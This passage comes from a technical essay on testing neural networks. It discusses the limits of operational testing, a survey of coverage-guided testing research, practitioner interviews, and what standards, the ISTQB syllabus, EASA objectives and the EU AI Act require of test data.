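None of these experiments used inputs from a deployed system. The "operational" data came from MNIST, CIFAR, ImageNet and a driving dataset, with the labels hidden until the method needed them. Li and colleagues simulated changes in the field by swapping training labels, covering parts of road images, altering the lighting and lowering the resolution. The experiments are good evidence of how many labels a method saves, but they don't measure how often operational testing finds a problem that an earlier test set missed.

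Field data are hard to get. The companies that run a service hold the logs, which may contain private information, and outside researchers usually don't have access to them. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a method that needs an operational profile, which includes each subject's share of use. Without real usage data, it sets that share by the size of a benchmark dataset, so a subject with more benchmark questions gets more weight, regardless of how often users ask about it. The paper warns that such substitutes don't suit real deployments.

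Developers also can't sample inputs from real use until people use the system. A hospital can run a model on its own scans for some months without showing doctors the results, and a car company can record what its software would have done while a person drives. But a recording can't show how the traffic would have reacted to the software's choices. A chatbot's users may also start asking for different things once they learn what it can do.

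The system can also affect the labels. If a sepsis alert is correct and a doctor gives antibiotics early enough to prevent the illness, the record shows an alert and no sepsis, which counts as a false alarm. A hospital that tests the model on such records will underestimate its accuracy.

Field inputs also tend to arrive in groups, such as frames from one drive or questions from one user. Kaur uses a standard correction for this. With m inputs per group and a correlation ρ between results in the same group, the number of independent inputs that a sample of n is worth is about

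$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

When 500 labelled frames come from 20 drives, with 25 frames per drive and a correlation of 0.1 within each drive, the sample is about as informative as 147 independent frames. Very rare failures are hard to rule out even with a large independent sample, because finding no failures in n frames only shows, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

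Finally, an estimate describes the period its sample came from. A developer who wants to know whether a model is getting worse has to keep sampling, and small changes take many labels to detect. Kaur calculates that distinguishing a failure rate of 1% from one of 0.5% with 80% probability takes about 3,700 independent inputs from before the change and the same number from after it. A team that labels 200 inputs a month would need about a year and a half to collect each sample, and the inputs may well have changed again by the time the second is complete.

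## Surveys of research practice and the text of standards

Most of the experiments on coverage, generated inputs and even operational testing used MNIST, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, and a survey of the research shows how common this is. Standards bodies, regulators and legislators have begun to set out how people should test AI systems, and the requirements in their texts are much more extensive for test data than for neuron coverage.

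### The datasets behind 89 papers

Guo and colleagues looked for papers on coverage-guided testing from October 2017 to April 2025. They went through four software engineering conferences and three journals by hand, used what they found to choose search terms for seven databases, and then followed up citations. Of the 89 papers they kept, these are the numbers that used the most popular datasets and families of networks:

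| Dataset or network | Papers | Share of the 89 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 64 | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | 48 | 54% |
| ImageNet | 25 | 28% |
| LeNet | 50 | 56% |
| VGG | 44 | 49% |
| ResNet | 41 | 46% |

LeNet is a family of small digit classifiers from the 1990s. Few of the papers used text, sound or tabular data, and few tested transformers. Ren et al. and Wei et al. have since begun to fill this gap.

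Researchers have practical reasons to test coverage criteria on small open datasets. An experiment like that of Dong and colleagues, which took a lot of computation even with MNIST and CIFAR-10, would take far more with large models. Open datasets are also reasonable for checking whether coverage tracks errors on one kind of input. If a criterion fails even on MNIST, testers have little reason to trust it elsewhere, though success on MNIST is only weak evidence that it will work on street scenes or medical scans.

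Open datasets are a bigger problem when researchers want to know whether coverage can show testers what a test suite lacks. Researchers have mostly tested coverage on these datasets, which contain no examples of what their makers left out. Researchers can therefore only check this by creating gaps themselves, as Byun and colleagues did when they removed the 2s and 6s. A measure that reveals all of these gaps could still fail to reveal a lack of fog if no picture in the dataset shows fog.

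The counts describe only work on coverage. Research that starts from shifts in real data, such as *WILDS*, falls outside the survey.

### No agreed way to judge a criterion

Guo and colleagues also recorded how researchers evaluate coverage criteria, and concluded that the field has no agreed method. They list 28 things to check, from robustness to memory use, and 11 ways to prepare the test suites.

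The most common check involving errors, used in nine papers, was to add error-revealing inputs to a test suite and measure whether coverage rose. As with *DeepGauge*, a rise may reflect only the suite's larger size. Five papers avoided this problem by replacing some of the suite's inputs with error-revealing ones, so that its size stayed the same.

The choice of method can change whether a coverage criterion appears to track errors. According to the survey, Yan and colleagues (2024) compared suites of equal size with different shares of adversarial examples, and found that surprise coverage rose with the number of errors while criteria based on neuron outputs didn't. Aghababaeyan and colleagues, who counted groups of similar errors, found no significant correlation between distance-based surprise coverage and faults. Both results may be right, because adversarial examples often produce the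 unusual activations that surprise coverage measures, while ordinary errors don't necessarily produce them.

The most common measure for programs that generate tests is the number or proportion of inputs that reveal errors, which 36 papers report. Only eight papers check what the coverage guidance contributed, and Guo and colleagues say its actual effect has not been explored enough.

They recommend that evaluation datasets mirror real deployment, including both distribution shifts and adversarial changes. It would be better to keep these two separate. A dataset with many adversarial examples doesn't mirror the deployment of a system that nobody attacks, and testing on it would overestimate that system's error rate.

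### What developers do

Interviews with developers suggest that they know test accuracy can mislead. *Zeno* (2023), which presents a tool for examining a model's behaviour, includes interviews with 18 practitioners who work on products such as chatbots, voice assistants and speech training. All 18 try to improve overall scores such as accuracy while developing a model, and all also check it on real use cases. One admitted that a model with good results on its training data can perform much worse in the finished product.

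Ten of the 18 build their own test sets to find out how common a suspected failure is. The technical head of a voice assistant company, for example, keeps sets of text with common typing mistakes, paired with valid outputs, and tests against them before each release. This is closer to testing from requirements than to coverage, and it has the same weakness as a list of driving conditions, because someone has to suspect the failure first. Two of the 18 were exploring automated ways to discover errors but still relied mainly on feedback from people.

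Practitioners interviewed for *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (2023) have two ways to get a better measure than accuracy on a test set. Some put the model into production and measure a business result, such as whether a new trading system makes more profit than the old one. Others, who can't do that, ask experts or users to judge the outputs. Measuring a business result requires no labels and uses real inputs, but any errors during the test affect customers, which may be acceptable for a shopping site but not for a car.

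These are small groups of people who agreed to talk to researchers, so "18 out of 18" doesn't mean that every developer checks real use cases.

### Neuron coverage in standards and training

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published *Guidelines on the testing of AI-based systems* (2020) as a technical report, which provides information but doesn't set requirements. Its chapter on black-box testing covers combinatorial, back-to-back and metamorphic testing. It also covers A/B testing, which compares two versions of a system statistically, and exploratory testing, in which testers devise new tests as they learn from earlier ones. The chapter on white-box testing of neural networks lists neuron, threshold, sign-change, value-change, sign-sign and layer coverage.

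The Johner Institute, a consultancy for makers of medical devices, complains that the report gives each measure a couple of sentences and doesn't explain how valid any of them is for a given kind of input or network. It also objects to counting a neuron as active whenever its output exceeds zero, which doesn't work for sigmoid neurons because their output is always above zero. The institute advises auditors not to ask companies to follow the report. (It publishes guidelines of its own, which it recommends instead, but the objection about sigmoid neurons is correct.)

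ISO/IEC's *Overview of testing AI systems* (2025) is a technical specification and contains requirements. Testers have to identify what could go wrong, estimate how likely and how serious each risk is, and choose a suitable response, which may be a kind of test, a review of the data or something other than testing. The clause on specialist coverage measures takes up two pages at most. Coverage is therefore one of many tools, and testers choose it if it suits a risk they have identified. For ordinary code below the model level, the specification refers testers to structure-based techniques.

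A third text, the *Certified Tester AI-Testing Syllabus* (Dussa-Zieger, Reid and colleagues, 2026), matters because it sets out what candidates must know for the certification exam in AI testing run by the International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB). Its section on coverage takes up less than one of its 93 pages. The section presents neuron, k-multisection and boundary coverage as ways to find parts of a network that the tests haven't exercised, and it sets no target for any of them.

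Two of the syllabus's definitions differ from those of Ma and colleagues. The syllabus divides each neuron's "possible output range" into k sections, whereas Ma and colleagues divide the range seen in training. A ReLU's possible outputs have no upper limit, so their range can't be divided into k equal sections. The syllabus also defines boundary coverage as the share of neurons whose outputs go above or below their training range. In the three-neuron network, test E pushes one neuron above its range, which gives 1/3 by this definition and 1/6 by the original formula.

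The syllabus warns that coverage doesn't guarantee that a network will cope with real-world variation, because a network can produce the right activations for the wrong reasons. It recommends also using techniques such as adversarial and metamorphic testing, and notes that few commercial tools support these coverage measures. Its warning and recommendation are close to what the experiments support. It goes further than the experiments in suggesting that neurons that never activate may indicate doubtful performance. They sometimes do, but a neuron like h3 can stay inactive without harm.

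Aviation requires MC/DC for the most critical code but is taking a different approach to neural networks. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) describes objectives that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects to apply to AI. One is to cover every pair of values of the parameters that describe the system's *operational design domain*, the conditions in which it is meant to work. This objective applies coverage to operating conditions, which engineers can name and check against requirements. Tests that meet it could still miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions are present at once.

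### Requirements for test data

The texts are much firmer about data. Dussa-Zieger and colleagues state that the test set must be a representative sample of the inputs in operation and completely independent of the training data. They let developers split one dataset at random into training and test sets, provided the dataset itself is representative. Open datasets seldom meet that condition because their makers collected them without a particular product in mind.

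To check the condition, testers first describe the expected inputs, with help from experts, records of existing systems or trusted benchmark datasets. They then compare the test set with this description, using statistical tests such as chi-squared, and keep checking real inputs after release. Relying on benchmark datasets is risky because the test set may come from the same data as the description. The syllabus gives NIST, the American standards institute, as an example of a trusted source, and MNIST was built from NIST's handwriting collections. If a team used MNIST to describe real handwriting, the MNIST test set would pass the check even if the handwriting in deployment were different.

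A statistical test can also overlook a rare condition. Suppose 0.3% of the inputs in use are foggy and a test set of 1,000 pictures contains no fog. With q for the share of foggy inputs, the chi-squared statistic for foggy and clear pictures is

$$\chi^2=\frac{nq}{1-q}=\frac{1{,}000\times 0.003}{0.997}\approx 3.0$$

The usual threshold for a significant difference is 3.84, so the test set passes. If the model fails on every foggy input and on 0.1% of the others, its failure rate in use is about four times the rate estimated from the test set.

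The syllabus also works out how many tests a claim about accuracy needs. For a margin of error e of 4 points at 95% confidence, under the most cautious assumption about the true accuracy p, the number is

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{e^2}=\frac{1.96^2\times 0.25}{0.04^2}\approx 601$$

If the requirement is 98% accuracy, at least 589 of the 601 tests must pass. By chance, a model with a true accuracy of exactly 98% would fall short about 40% of the time, and one with a true accuracy of 97% would meet the requirement about 9% of the time.

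For safety-critical systems, the syllabus gives the example of "99% reliability with 95% confidence", which takes 299 tests without a failure and agrees with the 3/n rule. But a 1% failure rate is high for such systems. One that classifies 30 camera frames a second could still misclassify one about every three seconds.

Dussa-Zieger and colleagues also ask testers to confirm that a model performs as well inside the complete system as it did alone. Wang and colleagues' comparison of APIs and chatbots shows why this check is useful.

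*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* reports that, under EASA's expected objectives, a company seeking approval also has to set requirements for the completeness and representativeness of its data, and later confirm that its test set covers the whole operational design domain. EASA treats data as representative if they follow the distribution prescribed for the inputs. If that distribution has too few aircraft at low altitude, a test set can match it perfectly and still differ from real traffic.

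When some pairs of conditions are rare, a representative test set has to be very large to achieve pairwise coverage. If a pair occurs in one input out of 10,000, a random sample needs about 30,000 inputs for a 95% chance of including it. A company can collect a smaller sample and add the rare pairs deliberately, but to estimate accuracy in use it then has to reweight the results or keep the two sets apart.

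The definitions in the 2025 ISO/IEC specification are less explicit on this point. The specification defines test data as data used to assess the performance of a final model, and requires that they not overlap with the training data. A random tenth of MNIST held out from training fits this definition for any digit-recognition model, wherever its users are. The specification does list data representativeness testing as an option for teams that identify unrepresentative data as a risk.

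It also calls for repeating the initial model tests periodically, to make sure that performance in production stays consistent. If a model doesn't change after release, repeating the tests can reveal a fault in the surrounding software or hardware but not a change in the inputs, because the model will give the same answers to the same test pictures however much the users' pictures have changed.

The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires representative data for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education and medical devices. Under Article 10, training, validation and test data must be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" in view of the system's intended purpose. The data must also take account of the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" where the provider intends the system to be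 used, but the article doesn't mention neuron coverage.

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. The National Law Review (2026) gives the dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

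Article 10 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring that test data match deployment, but it refers to the system's intended use, which the provider specifies. If the provider of an eye-screening system specified photographs taken in a darkened room, its test data could represent that use well but not conditions in the Thai clinics that tried Google's system, most of which had no such room. The Act also requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after they go on sale, which could reveal such a mismatch, but only after the system had been used on patients.
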